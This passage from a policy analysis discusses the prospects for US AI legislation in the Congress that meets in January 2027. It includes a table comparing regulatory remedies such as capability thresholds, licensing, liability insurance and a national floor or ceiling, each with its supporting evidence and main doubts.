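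Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, which makes a floor more likely than a ceiling in the House, but they will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring judged the scope and timing of any law uncertain. At the December discussion, Butler didn't expect a law within a year, and Fiefia wasn't confident of a comprehensive one.

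### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Link addressed | Best supporting evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold based on either revenue or research spending | 2 | Theory: a company with few sales can still cause a very large disaster | Misses cheap distilled models |
| Threshold based on capability | 2 | Theory: duties should follow the harm a product could do | Someone must test the model first, and tests can miss dangers |
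| Basic duties for all, heavier ones by risk | 2, and perhaps 5 | Fewer deaths after American states licensed midwives | Reports may not make a model safer |
| Closer supervision of entrants | 2 | Incidents at new commuter airlines peaked in the third year | No good measure of its effect; growth may matter more than age |
| Licensing | 2 and 4 | Midwife licensing, and theory about valuable bank licences | Incumbents may shape the licence to exclude rivals |
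| Liability and compulsory insurance | 2 and 3 | Theory: small firms can't pay for large disasters | Insurers can't yet price the risk |
| Public help with compliance costs | 1 | Theory: fixed costs weigh more on small firms | No direct evidence on safety; may subsidise rich start-ups |
| Conditions for foreign developers | 2 and 6 | Ships had fewer defects after port inspections | Open-weight models cross borders freely |
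| National floor | 6 | Federal minimums stopped states from weakening written pollution rules | States may still enforce the rules less |
| National ceiling | 1 and 6 | One set of rules costs less to follow than several | Makes any gap in the federal law nationwide |
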